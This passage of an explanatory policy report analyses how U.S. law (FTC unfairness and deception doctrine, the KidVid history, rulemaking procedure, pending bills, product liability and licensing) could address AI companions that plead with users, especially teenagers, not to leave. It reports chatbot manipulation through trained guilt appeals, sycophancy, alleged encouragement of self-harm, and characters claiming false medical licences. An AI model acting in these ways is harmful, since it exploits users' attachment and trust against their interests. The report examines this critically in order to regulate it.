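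**Whether the teenager can reasonably avoid the injury** is debatable. An operator will argue that anyone can close an app and that the teenager's parents can set limits on the phone. Ambrose recommends parental controls over broader restrictions on chatbots. Under the 1980 letter, however, unfairness covers sellers who create or exploit an obstacle to free decision-making, including those who exert undue influence over highly susceptible buyers. An operator arguably fits this description if its companion becomes a teenager's closest confidant over several months, then uses that position to stop the teenager from leaving.

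The farewell experiments partly support both sides. Participants' polite replies suggest a real obstacle to leaving, but on average people left in under two minutes. The experiments included no devoted 15-year-old users, so neither side can be sure how one would behave.

Parental controls would matter most if they addressed this practice. A setting that stops all emotional appeals after 10 p.m., with a clear notice to parents, would make the injury easier to avoid. A general time limit hidden in a menu would help the operator much less, since the judge gave little weight to Amazon's controls.

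The last step is to compare the injury with the benefits. Companions can relieve loneliness, at least for a while, and nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported asking a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a brief from Congress's audit office. If the FTC challenged companions as such, it would have to weigh all of this against the harm.

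The case should therefore challenge only the companion's plea to stay. A companion can comfort users and still let them go to bed, just as Amazon could have offered simple purchases with a consent screen. In the farewell experiments, the teaser did not make people expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation more, so it is hard to see what benefit users would lose without it. Some adults may like a companion that begs them to stay, but a case limited to minors, or to pleas that continue after a user has said goodbye twice, would avoid most of that objection.

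The present FTC gives weight to a product's benefits. In December 2025 it cancelled its own 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews. Mufarrige argued that the FTC had failed to show in its original complaint that injury was likely, and had ignored the technology's obvious benefits. A complaint that simply described a companion as addictive would probably meet the same objections inside the agency.

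### What the FTC has done about companions

In the FTC's 2024 staff guidance, Atleson warned companies not to manipulate people through their attachment to a chatbot, "such as by inducing people to pay for more services". He also said a bot shouldn't plead with users who try to cancel a subscription. The first warning clearly covers the outfit. Neither quite covers the goodnight plea, because the teenager isn't buying or cancelling anything. The guidance is only staff advice, so the FTC could not penalise a company for ignoring it and would still have to prove unfairness or deception.

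In January 2025 the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Replika, accusing it of misleading advertising and of designing its companions to make users emotionally dependent, including by pushing paid upgrades at intimate moments. The complaint was 67 pages long, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026). Anyone can file such a complaint, and the FTC doesn't have to act on it or explain why it hasn't. The agency has not announced a case against Replika.

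The same month, the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Department of Justice over alleged risks to young users. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman days later, opposed the referral. The complaint was not made public, and no lawsuit appears to have followed.

Under Ferguson, the FTC chose to study companions first. Its September 2025 inquiry relies on Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. The seven companies had to provide data on revenue and use, as well as monthly complaint statistics by topic and age group, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. These records could fill some gaps in the case over the plea.

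Although the FTC called its inquiry a study, the commissioners sounded alarmed. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC probes AI ‘friendship’ chatbots for risks to kids* quotes Melissa Holyoak, then a commissioner, on reports that employees may have warned their companies about inadequate protection for young users. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) opens with the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT. Meador noted that the study had no specific law enforcement purpose but wanted the FTC to act if later, targeted investigations found violations.

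In April 2026 the FTC was still telling Congress that the study would help it understand the industry, and it reported no findings. Its description emphasised how companies test for harm to children and inform parents, and did not mention pleas, teasers or paid affection. A month earlier, Mufarrige had promised that the study would increase transparency "without depressing innovation in AI".

By January 2026, new FTC rules on AI looked unlikely. *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (Coyer, 2026) reports that Mufarrige told a privacy conference that month "there's no appetite for anything AI-related" among the agency's planned rules. The FTC could still bring lawsuits, and in the same talk Mufarrige said he expected children's privacy to play a big part in that year's enforcement.

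The FTC's AI cases are mostly about false advertising. DiResta (2026) surveyed them in August in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, and none was against the operator of an AI companion. They involved companies such as Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as about 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector did little better than a coin toss on ordinary writing. DiResta concludes that the agency has pulled back from cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that misdescribe them.

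Under that approach, the most likely case against a companion app would start with a promise the operator made in its own name, such as that the app is safe for teenagers or that its companions never pressure users to stay. If chat transcripts showed the promise was false, the FTC would have an ordinary deception case and would not need to decide whether a chatbot's expressions of sadness are misleading. It would be much harder to bring a case against an operator that made no promises.

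The FTC's wider investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, confirmed in September 2026, might still lead to broader action. It concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, but neither the agency nor the first news reports identified the conduct it is examining, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). By early December the FTC had announced no case over a companion's manipulation of its users. States have moved faster. Eight sued OpenAI in October over ChatGPT's effects on children, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

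Character Technologies, one of the seven companies in the FTC's study, was in bankruptcy by October 2026, and 40 attorneys general asked for protections for users in any sale of the business. The company had voluntarily restricted what minors could do on Character.AI, but the states fear that a buyer could lift these restrictions, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The FTC usually writes its settlements to bind a company's successors, so an order obtained before the bankruptcy could have made the restrictions much harder to undo.

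## Making an industry-wide federal rule after the failure of 1978

An FTC rule would bind every operator of AI companions, whereas an order binds one company. A company that broke the rule could face civil penalties and refund claims that are much harder for the FTC to win under Section 5 alone. In 1978 the FTC tried to write such a rule for children's television advertising. The attempt, known as KidVid, ended three years later without a rule, but it left a restriction in the FTC Act that still limits what the agency could do about companions.

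### What the FTC proposed

KidVid began with petitions from Consumers Union, Action for Children's Television and the Center for Science in the Public Interest. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *FTC Children's Advertising*, the groups wanted to ban advertisements for sugared snacks from programmes directed at children or whose audience was at least half children. The head of the Food and Drug Administration also urged the FTC to act, because of tooth decay.

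The FTC's staff went much further than the petitions. Beales (2004), in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*, lists the three measures on which the agency invited comments in April 1978:

- A ban on all television advertising, for any product, to audiences with a significant proportion of children too young to understand its selling purpose. The staff initially put that age at under eight.
- A ban on advertising the foods most dangerous to teeth to audiences with a significant proportion of children aged 8 to 11.
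- A requirement that advertisers of other sugared foods pay for health or nutrition messages to balance their commercials to those older children.

Tracy Westen, the FTC official in charge of the rulemaking, writes in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (2006) that the proceeding also covered possible limits on host-selling and on messages such as "sugar is fun", but that these received less attention.

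The first ban relied on evidence about how small children see commercials. Psychologists told the FTC that children aged three to five thought the characters were real and lived inside the television set. Slightly older children said they could tell a commercial from a programme, but when pressed on the difference, they might say that the commercial was funnier. The staff eventually concluded that children aged six and under cannot understand or evaluate an advertisement's persuasive message.

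Westen's team based its legal theory on subliminal advertising, which it considered deceptive because the message got past people's conscious defences. It reasoned that a child who did not know a commercial was selling something was equally defenceless. In its notice, the FTC said the advertising might be both unfair and deceptive. Foote and Mnookin (1980), in *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade*, faulted the agency for relying mainly on unfairness, which had few precedents at the time, rather than on deception, which was well established and had tighter limits.

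### How the rulemaking collapsed

*The Washington Post* published its "national nanny" editorial on March 1, 1978, eight weeks before the formal notice. It called the plan a "preposterous intervention" that would protect children from their parents' weaknesses. Michael Pertschuk, the FTC's chairman, had assumed few politicians would side with junk-food advertisers against children's health. In *Stoning the National Nanny* (1981), he recalls that the editorial deprived the FTC of its best political argument, the defence of the family, because opponents could now accuse the agency of undermining parents.

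Advertisers then tried to remove Pertschuk from the proceeding. In November 1977 he had told a conference held by Action for Children's Television, one of the petitioners, that advertisers exploit children's credulity. A year later, a district court ruled that he had prejudged the facts and barred him from taking part. The D.C. Circuit reversed that order in *Association of National Advertisers, Inc., et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980). It reasoned that rulemaking is closer to legislating than to judging a case, so commissioners must be free to discuss policy in public. Opponents can disqualify a commissioner only with clear and convincing proof of "an unalterably closed mind".

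Pertschuk withdrew anyway to keep the proceeding looking fair, which left four commissioners to vote. The ruling still protects outspoken commissioners, so Meador, who opened his statement on the companion study by describing a teenager's suicide, could probably vote on a companion rule.

The record grew to more than 60,000 pages of written comments and 6,000 pages of hearing transcripts. The affected industries, including cereal, sugar, candy, toys and broadcasting, raised $16 million to fight the proposal, equal to about a quarter of the FTC's budget. Cigarette companies joined them, though they weren't advertising to children, because they expected to be regulated next. Westen believes the FTC united these opponents by putting every remedy into one proceeding.

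They also put pressure on the agency through Congress. Riegel (1981), in *The FTC in the 1980's*, calls the bill that renewed the FTC's authorization the agency's "Achilles' heel". In the spring of 1980 Congress let the agency's funding lapse, and the FTC briefly shut down. The FTC Improvements Act, which became law that May, barred any KidVid rule based on unfairness, let Congress veto FTC rules and added new steps to rulemaking. Ronald Reagan won the presidency in November and appointed a chairman who opposed the proceeding. In March 1981 the staff recommended ending it, and the FTC did so that autumn.

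### Why the staff found no remedy

The staff's final report called television advertising to children "a legitimate cause for public concern" but found no "workable solutions" that the FTC could adopt by rule. Disclosures would not help young children, who would fail to understand them for the same reason they failed to understand the commercials. That left a ban, and the staff had to decide which programmes it would cover.

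| Share of the audience aged two to six that would trigger the ban | Network programmes affected |
|---|---|
| 50% | Only *Captain Kangaroo* |
| 30% | Only *Captain Kangaroo* |
| 20% | 24, mostly on weekend mornings |

At the 20% threshold, up to four-fifths of the viewers would have been older than the children the ban was meant to protect. The ban would also have missed most of what those children watched, since weekend mornings made up only 13% of their viewing. Defining it by a programme's popularity with young children was no better because, according to Westen, their favourite was *I Love Lucy*. Broadcasters added that advertising paid for children's programmes, so a ban would penalise the programmes that were best at attracting small children.

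Each conversation with an AI companion has only one user, so an operator that knows a user is 15 can turn off emotional appeals for that user without changing anything for adults. This removes the mixed-audience problem that defeated the first KidVid ban.

Operators often have to estimate a user's age, but their mistakes would do little damage under a rule that only banned companions from pleading with users believed to be minors. An adult mistaken for a 15-year-old would get a companion that didn't plead with them to stay. If the law instead banned companions for minors, the same mistake would lock the adult out, and operators would need stronger proof of age. Ambrose lists age verification and blanket bans among the ineffective ideas that legislators have carried over from social media bills. That criticism applies much more to a ban on companions than to the narrower rule.

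The other two KidVid proposals failed because of problems that better information about age would not fix. To ban advertising for the foods worst for teeth, the FTC needed a way to rank foods by dental harm. Sugar content was not enough, because stickiness and how often people eat a food also matter. The ban might have covered raisins but not soda. The staff found no ranking method that scientists accepted widely enough to support a rule.

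A rule that banned "manipulative" replies from AI companions would have a similar problem, because there is no agreed scale for manipulation. A rule that defined the banned replies by their content and timing would avoid this.

The third KidVid proposal, which called for balancing messages, needed evidence that commercials shaped children's long-term attitudes to nutrition. The staff could not show that they did, and found little evidence that television advertising increased consumption of sugared foods. A rule on AI companions based on dependence or lost sleep would now have the same weakness, because the farewell experiments measured neither.

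### Overreach or lobbying

Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau when he wrote about KidVid, considers it a lesson in overreach. He argues that parents can refuse to buy cereal, and that the agency succeeds when it tackles practices they cannot control, such as commercials for toys that don't work as shown or telephone charges that children run up.

By that standard, the goodnight plea is an intermediate case. A parent can take the phone away or delete the app, but the plea comes in a private conversation that the parent usually doesn't see. A parent who doesn't know about the practice is much like one who first learns of the calls from the telephone bill.

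Westen and Pertschuk put more weight on lobbying, and some of the evidence for their view comes from rules unrelated to children. Business groups also fought a rule that would have made funeral directors disclose their prices. In May 1982 Congress used its new veto against a rule on used cars, and GAO reported that two FTC commissioners expected this to encourage other interest groups. The courts later struck down the veto. KidVid's excesses alone don't easily explain why Congress blocked the used-car rule.

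All three men were defending a position, and Westen and Pertschuk were also defending their own work, though both concede mistakes. Pertschuk admits that he neglected Congress and should have toned down some of his speeches. Westen says that the proceeding ended "primarily for political reasons" but that his team had not solved the substantive problems.

The sequence of events supports Westen. Congress removed unfairness as a basis for the rule almost a year before the staff reported, and by the time the staff wrote its conclusions, it knew that the votes for a rule were gone. But the audience figures are still a serious objection, because even a sympathetic commission would have struggled to defend a ban that mostly affected older viewers. Lobbying ended the proceeding, but the broadest ban would probably have failed even without the lobbying. Neither the lobbying nor the audience figures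 disproved the finding about young children.

Westen's advice to pursue one remedy at a time is useful for regulating AI companions. A rule on "engagement-maximizing AI" would draw opposition from almost every technology company, while makers of homework tutors or wellness apps would have little reason to oppose a rule against false promises at the end of a conversation.

### Whether the 1980 restriction covers companions

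The restriction, now in 15 U.S.C. 57a(h), forbids the FTC from making a rule in the KidVid proceeding "or in any substantially similar proceeding" on the ground that "such advertising constitutes an unfair act or practice". No court appears to have decided what "substantially similar" means. The risk that the restriction would block a companion rule grows as the rule comes closer to regulating children's advertising as unfair.

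| Possible rule based on unfairness | Would the restriction block it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No advertisements in chats with children under 12 | Very likely | It has the same subject and audience as KidVid. |
| No sales by the companion to users under 18 | Uncertain | KidVid considered host-selling, but its proposals stopped at age 11. |
| No emotional appeals when a minor says goodbye | Probably not | The plea advertises nothing. |
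| No emotional appeals when any user says goodbye | Very unlikely | The rule concerns neither advertising nor children in particular. |

An operator could argue that an ad-supported app pleads with teenagers to show them more advertisements, so a rule against pleading is really about advertising. This stretches the words "such advertising" a long way. But the FTC could weaken its own position if its notice repeatedly compared companions with cereal commercials, because an operator would quote those comparisons to show that the proceedings were similar.

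The restriction mentions only unfairness, so the FTC could still base a rule on deception. It could even take up advertising aimed at very young children again on that basis, and Westen says the staff deliberately left its evidence for future regulators to use. A deception rule for companions would have the same limit as a deception case, because it could forbid a companion from falsely promising a secret but not from honestly pleading with the user to stay.

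The FTC's proposed policy statement of July 2026 on undisclosed objectives in AI design might also cover an operator that trains its companion to prolong conversations. But a critical Techdirt article explains that developers could avoid liability by clearly disclosing the objective. An operator could therefore post a notice and keep sending pleas to keep talking. Techdirt also objects that the proposal does not identify any deceived consumers. The FTC can publish a policy statement without that evidence, but it would need far more to support a binding rule.

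### The steps to a rule, and the click-to-cancel decision

Most federal agencies can publish a proposal, collect written comments and issue a final rule. The FTC has to follow a slower "hybrid" procedure when it writes a consumer rule on its own initiative, as ACUS's *Hybrid Rulemaking Procedures of the Federal Trade Commission* (1979) describes. ACUS is the federal body that advises agencies on procedure. With the changes Congress made in 1980 and 1994, the main steps are:

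1. The FTC publishes an advance notice that describes the problem and possible alternatives, and sends it to committees in Congress.
2. Before proposing a rule, it must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, based on its earlier orders or other evidence of a widespread pattern.
3. It publishes the proposed text and its reasons. If the rule would have a large economic effect, it also publishes a preliminary analysis of the costs, benefits and alternatives.
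4. It gives interested people an opportunity for an oral hearing, with limited cross-examination on disputed facts.
5. It issues the final rule with a final analysis and a statement on how common the practice is, why it is unfair or deceptive, and what the rule will do to the economy.

A court can then strike down the rule if the record does not contain substantial evidence for it.

The FTC could meet the prevalence requirement more easily for pleas to stay than for the other practices. De Freitas and colleagues found emotional pressure to stay in five of the six popular apps they tested. At a hearing, though, an operator could question the researchers about using GPT-4o to play the users and about not measuring injuries.

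The time the FTC takes to make a rule varies greatly. It needed a little over two years for its 2024 rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, a practice that few companies would openly defend. Contested rules take longer, and the agency never finishes some of them. Regulation's *Getting Nowhere at the FTC* (1981) examined another proceeding, announced in 1975, and asked whether the procedure was producing only "expensive records unrelated to any final decision".

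The click-to-cancel rule shows how one missed step can waste years of work. It would have required companies to make a subscription as easy to cancel as to start. The FTC published its advance notice in 2019, proposed the rule in 2023 and adopted it in October 2024. It skipped the preliminary economic analysis because it estimated that the rule would affect the economy by less than $100 million a year, the level at which the law requires one. The hearing's presiding officer then found that the effect would exceed that figure. The FTC published a final analysis with the rule but never did the preliminary one.

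In July 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck down the entire rule, days before companies had to comply with its main provisions. It held that the FTC had not let businesses comment on the rule's costs and alternatives while their comments might still have changed the outcome. The court did not decide that companies may make cancellation difficult, and it expressly declined to endorse unfair or deceptive subscription practices.

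The FTC might be tempted to make the same estimate for a companion rule, since many companion apps are small and a rule that covered only them could plausibly cost less than $100 million a year. A definition that also included ChatGPT and Gemini could easily cost more. The law has other triggers for the preliminary analysis, including a significant effect on the businesses or consumers concerned. The FTC would be safest doing the analysis whatever the estimate, which would add months but protect the years of work that follow.

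### When Congress orders the rule

Two rules that protect children succeeded by a different route. In each case, Congress described the practice, ordered the FTC to regulate it by a deadline, and let the agency use the ordinary notice-and-comment procedure.

The first concerned pay-per-call telephone services. The FTC issued a rule within a year of the 1992 law. The rule bans most advertising of these services to children under 12 and requires advertisements aimed at 12- to 17-year-olds to say that they need a parent's permission to call. This is a useful precedent for the 15-year-old in the goodnight example because it protects teenagers without treating them like small children.

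The second was the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which also led to a rule within a year. Operators of websites and online services must obtain verifiable parental consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13, if the service is directed at children or they know the child's age. The FTC had brought 11 cases under the rule by 2004, according to Beales.

Congress had already decided in both laws that the practice needed regulation, so the FTC did not have to prove unfairness from the beginning. A similar law on companions could also settle the doubt over the 1980 restriction by expressly authorising the rule. The law would still have to describe the practice clearly, or the FTC would have to work out for itself how to distinguish affection from manipulation.

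Subscription law shows how much a specific statute can help. Two months after the FTC lost the click-to-cancel rule, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a case over how it enrolled people in Prime and handled cancellations. The FTC had brought the case mainly under a 2010 law on online subscriptions.

The current FTC leadership also prefers this route. Mufarrige (2025), in *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025*, says the agency's privacy work centres on specific laws Congress has passed. He would use Section 5 only where a practice undermines consumer choice or empirical evidence satisfies the unfairness test. An agency with that view is unlikely to start another rulemaking like KidVid, but it might vigorously enforce a law on AI companions.

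### The bills in Congress

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, is the best-known federal proposal on AI companions. The original bill would ban companions for minors and require chatbot operators to verify users' ages and have their chatbots regularly disclose that they are not human. The ban would stop companions from pleading with teenagers to stay when they say goodnight, but it would also take away whatever comfort teenagers get from them.

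Other senators have proposed narrower bills. The SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would set federal standards for chatbots used by children. Among the dangers, Curtis names "unhealthy emotional dependence", the concern closest to a companion's plea, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported that a July bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm or engage in romantic interactions with children. A companion that said only that it would be lonely might not break either prohibition.

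Both chambers have also worked on broader packages for children's online safety. The House passed its version by a large bipartisan majority on June 29, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reported that a week earlier, Blumenthal had called the House's revised Kids Online Safety Act "dead in the Senate". On August 5, a Senate committee approved a rival version of that act, one of four proposals on addictive design and AI chatbots it advanced that day. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, which reported the votes, also says several senators consider the House package "toothless".

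By early December 2026 the House and Senate had apparently not reconciled these packages, and neither the GUARD Act nor any other federal law on AI companions appears to have been enacted. In 1980, Congress stopped the FTC from protecting children because it thought the agency had gone too far. Now large majorities want to act, and some of the senators holding out think the House hasn't gone far enough.

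## Handling adult users and conversations in which nothing is sold

Most precedents from advertising law assume an advertisement, a seller and a child, but an AI companion can exploit attachment without any of them. Suppose the user in the goodnight example is 40 rather than 15, and the companion pleads for more conversation but never offers an outfit. This conversation may differ from a television commercial in four ways: the companion sells nothing, it adapts to one person, nobody wrote or intended its words, and the user knows all this and wants it.

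### Taking time instead of money

A ban on host-selling would not cover this conversation, but Section 5 could if a false claim kept the user in the app.

The operator also gains more than the user's time. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide. She alleged, among other things, that the company had unjustly enriched itself with his subscription fees and personal data, and had used the data to hold his attention and collect more. The company replied that he had received premium features in return. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the claim proceed because it was too early to say that access to the app was adequate compensation for the data. The judge assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, but still accepted that a user may give up something valuable in a conversation in which nothing is sold.

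*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that online manipulation can damage people's economic interests, but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy. On that view, a companion that manipulates a user into staying another hour does the more serious wrong even if it never takes any money. The unfairness test doesn't count a loss of autonomy by itself as an injury, so a legislature that agreed with the paper would need a statute that does.

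### A message for one person

A regulator could record a cereal commercial and know what every child had seen. But each user of an AI companion sees different messages, and the software may tailor them to what that person has confided.

Uber has sent drivers who tried to log off messages saying that demand was high and urging them to keep earning. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in their work on online manipulation, judged these messages not manipulative because the pressure was open and barely targeted. They would worry if Uber secretly timed the messages for when a driver had bills to pay. A companion could time its messages in a similar way, since its memory may hold the date of a user's divorce or the hour when the user usually feels worst.

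One response is to limit a companion's memory. S.9051, a New York bill on chatbot features for minors, includes a 12-hour limit. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from an employers' group, calls the limit arbitrary and warns that it would disrupt customer service and accessibility tools. The limit would also stop a companion from remembering a birthday. A narrower rule could allow the memory but forbid operators from using it to keep someone who is trying to leave.

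### Words that nobody wrote

Someone writes every television commercial, but an AI companion may plead with a user to stay because its training rewarded long sessions, without anyone intending it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation must be intentional, so an accidental plea might not count under their definition. Some other philosophers define manipulation as careless influence, which better fits a company that rewards whatever keeps people talking without asking why they stay.

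The difference also matters in court. The eight states suing OpenAI mainly object to what they call unfounded claims of safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI could answer that flattery was a side effect of training, but that defense would be weaker if company records showed that employees had noticed how the flattery affected use and kept it.

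A law can avoid this argument by holding operators responsible regardless of intent, as the FCC does with stations. The Business Council objects that S.9051 extends liability to model developers and cloud providers that have no control over the operator's product. This is a good objection for a company that only rents out computers, but not for the operator.

### Whether an open plea is manipulation

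A well-drafted law can cover companions despite these three differences. An adult who understands a companion's plea and wants it is a harder case, because it's unclear whether the operator has done anything wrong.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which steers people's decisions in ways they are not aware of and could not easily discover. If someone openly tries to tempt a friend with a drink or make the friend feel guilty, the friend can take that into account. A friend who gives in has either made a poor decision or faced irresistible pressure, but has not been manipulated.

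Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, thinks influence can be manipulative even when it isn't hidden. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), he writes that many cases of manipulation involve influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". One of his examples is a person who says they will be devastated if a friend misses their birthday party. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he tells the interviewer that he will be "so sad and dispirited" if people dislike his book, then points out that this was manipulation.

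The two accounts give different answers depending on what the adult knows.

| What the adult knows about the plea | Hidden influence | Disrespect for reflective choice |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the companion will really be lonely | Manipulation, if the operator intends it | Manipulation or plain deception |
| Knows it is software, but not that the operator rewards pleas that work | Probably manipulation, if the operator intends it | Probably manipulation |
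| Knows about the reward, dislikes the pleas and stays anyway | Not manipulation | Probably manipulation |
| Knows about the reward and asked for the pleas | Not manipulation | Probably not manipulation |

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that an influence is hidden when it defeats people's reasonable assumptions, so people don't need to know every detail. This addresses a problem with banning hidden purposes that the second row seems to revive, which is that people rarely know why an advertiser chose a particular song. People assume that an insurance company's sentimental commercial is there to win customers. But a user may assume that a companion protests at bedtime because that suits its character, when the real reason is that protests raised the operator's retention figures.

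The accounts differ on the third row, and a legislator has to choose between them. If manipulation is hidden influence, the operator can fix it with a clear notice. If manipulation is disrespect for reflective choice, a notice may not be enough, because guilt and politeness can still keep people in a conversation when they know what is happening.

Sunstein's account of manipulation has its own difficulty with sincere emotion. He describes a girl who cries when her mother says she can't come to the girl's school play. If the tears are real, they are evidence the mother should consider, and the girl may not be manipulating her, though she is if she is faking. Unless a companion has feelings, its sadness is closer to the faked tears, because it gives the user no evidence that anyone will suffer. An adult who enjoys the companion as fiction already knows this.

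Sunstein concedes that his broadest definitions cover too much, and he treats manipulation as a matter of degree. In the interview published by the American Academy of Sciences and Letters, he says that the law shouldn't control all manipulation, and that disclosure and social norms may sometimes work better. His definition helps explain what is wrong with a guilt-inducing plea, but it would work poorly as a statute.

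### Why the law might leave adults alone

Adults often pay for things that play on their feelings, such as sad films and novels about jealous lovers. A widower may want an AI companion to say that it missed him, and to protest at bedtime because his wife used to. To stop this, the government would have to decide which expressions of affection an adult may ask for in private, and it would have to do so without good evidence of injury. Sunstein adds that people can learn from their own mistakes and may have a right to make them.

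Rules meant for children can burden adults too. The Business Council argues that S.9051 would make every adult pass an age check before using ordinary chatbot features. It also objects that an operator could be liable even if its chatbot disclosed in every conversation that it was an AI. Holding an operator liable when it has deceived no one is easier to defend if the user is 15. An adult who understood the disclosure and kept talking can reasonably say that the government should not interfere.

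### Why the law might protect them

Continued use is weak evidence that people want a product in their lives. Sunstein describes research in which university students asked for perhaps $50 or $100 to give up social media for a month. When researchers told them that everyone else in their group would give it up too, they were willing to pay for that to happen. They stayed partly because they feared being left out. That fear doesn't explain why people stay with a companion, since its use is private. But the research shows that someone can use a product constantly and still wish it did not exist. The interviewee who decided to leave Kindroid but couldn't stick to the decision had a similar conflict.

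Consent can also go out of date. A user who agreed to talk to a chatbot may love it a year later, when it pleads with them to stay, and by then the operator knows much more about what will persuade them.

Age is only a rough guide to who needs protection. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. This conduct would go far beyond pleading with a user to keep talking, but the allegations show why a law that protects only minors could miss some of the people at greatest risk.

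Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, traces the main objection to manipulation to a version of John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that people know what is best for them and should be free to decide it without being manipulated. This principle can support both leaving adults alone, because they know what is best for them, and protecting them from manipulation.

A default setting could address much of both arguments. The law could require operators to switch off emotional appeals at goodbye unless an adult switches them on. The widower could then keep his bedtime protests, and no one else would get them unasked. The companion must not suggest the change itself, or operators would train it to plead with users to turn the appeals on.

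### Product liability and duties of loyalty

Several other bodies of law, including product liability, don't depend on an advertisement. Product liability makes companies pay for injuries that defective products cause. In its strict form, the injured person doesn't have to prove that the company knew about the defect. This helps when a chatbot's behaviour emerged from training, because the company may not have known about it. The injured person must still show that the chatbot is a product, that its design is defective and that the defect caused the injury.

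Garcia used this law against Character Technologies, which argued that its app was a service, not a product. The judge ruled that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included missing age checks and reporting tools, no way to exclude indecent content, and characters programmed with human mannerisms.

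Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the decision as confirmation that courts are extending their approach from social media to AI. However, Goldman (2025) suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that Character.AI has settled, so the case won't resolve that disagreement.

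A chatbot's plea to stay falls on both sides of the judge's line between expression and design. Its words are expression, but the decision to reward long sessions is a design choice, and so are the mannerisms that make the plea convincing. The larger obstacle is that product liability mainly compensates people for physical harm, so an adult who is merely tired has little to sue over. The law is more useful when a conversation ends in a death or a serious illness. Bernard and Hendrix report that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before adding four more in October 2026. These cases may change how companies design chatbots, but only after someone has been badly hurt.

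A duty of loyalty would let regulators act before they can prove harm. Investment advisers owe their clients this duty because clients trust them and can't easily check their motives. In 1963 the Supreme Court considered an adviser that bought shares, recommended them to its clients and sold its own when the price rose. The Court held that regulators could make the adviser disclose this without proving that it meant to harm its clients or that they had lost money.

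An operator with a duty of loyalty like an investment adviser's could not use a lonely person's confidences against them. The duty would also cover a companion that adapts to each user, because it applies to the whole relationship rather than to a particular message. But a companion does not have a defined job as an adviser does. A court can tell whether an adviser's trades conflict with a client's interests, but it would struggle to decide what loyalty requires of an operator when a widower wants to talk until two in the morning.

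Disclosure might also satisfy the duty, as it would have in the 1963 case. The operator could then announce that it profits from long conversations and keep pleading with users to stay. A legislature could avoid both problems by specifying the conflict it wants to prevent. For example, it could forbid operators from rewarding a model for how long people stay after they say goodbye.

### Licensing and limits on addictive design

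Licensing law applies when a companion claims to be a doctor or therapist. In May 2026 Pennsylvania asked a court to stop Character Technologies from practising medicine without a licence. The state's Medical Practice Act does not require proof of injury, as the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) notes, so the case is much easier to bring than Garcia's. The state also doesn't have to show that a user believed the character, whereas Garcia's complaint never specifically alleged that Sewell thought the therapist characters were licensed.

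White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, found that characters on five companies' services (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when prompted. The reporter had picked or created doctor characters for the test, so the results show that these services allow such claims but not how often their companions make them unprompted.

By November 2026, seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). In a similar private claim, parents suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine when it planned how their daughter should reduce her anti-seizure medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

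Licensing protects adults as well as children, but only from false claims of expertise and unqualified advice. It doesn't cover a companion's message such as "I'll be lonely without you," because sending that message is not practising medicine. Operators could remove every therapist character and still let companions plead with users not to leave at bedtime.

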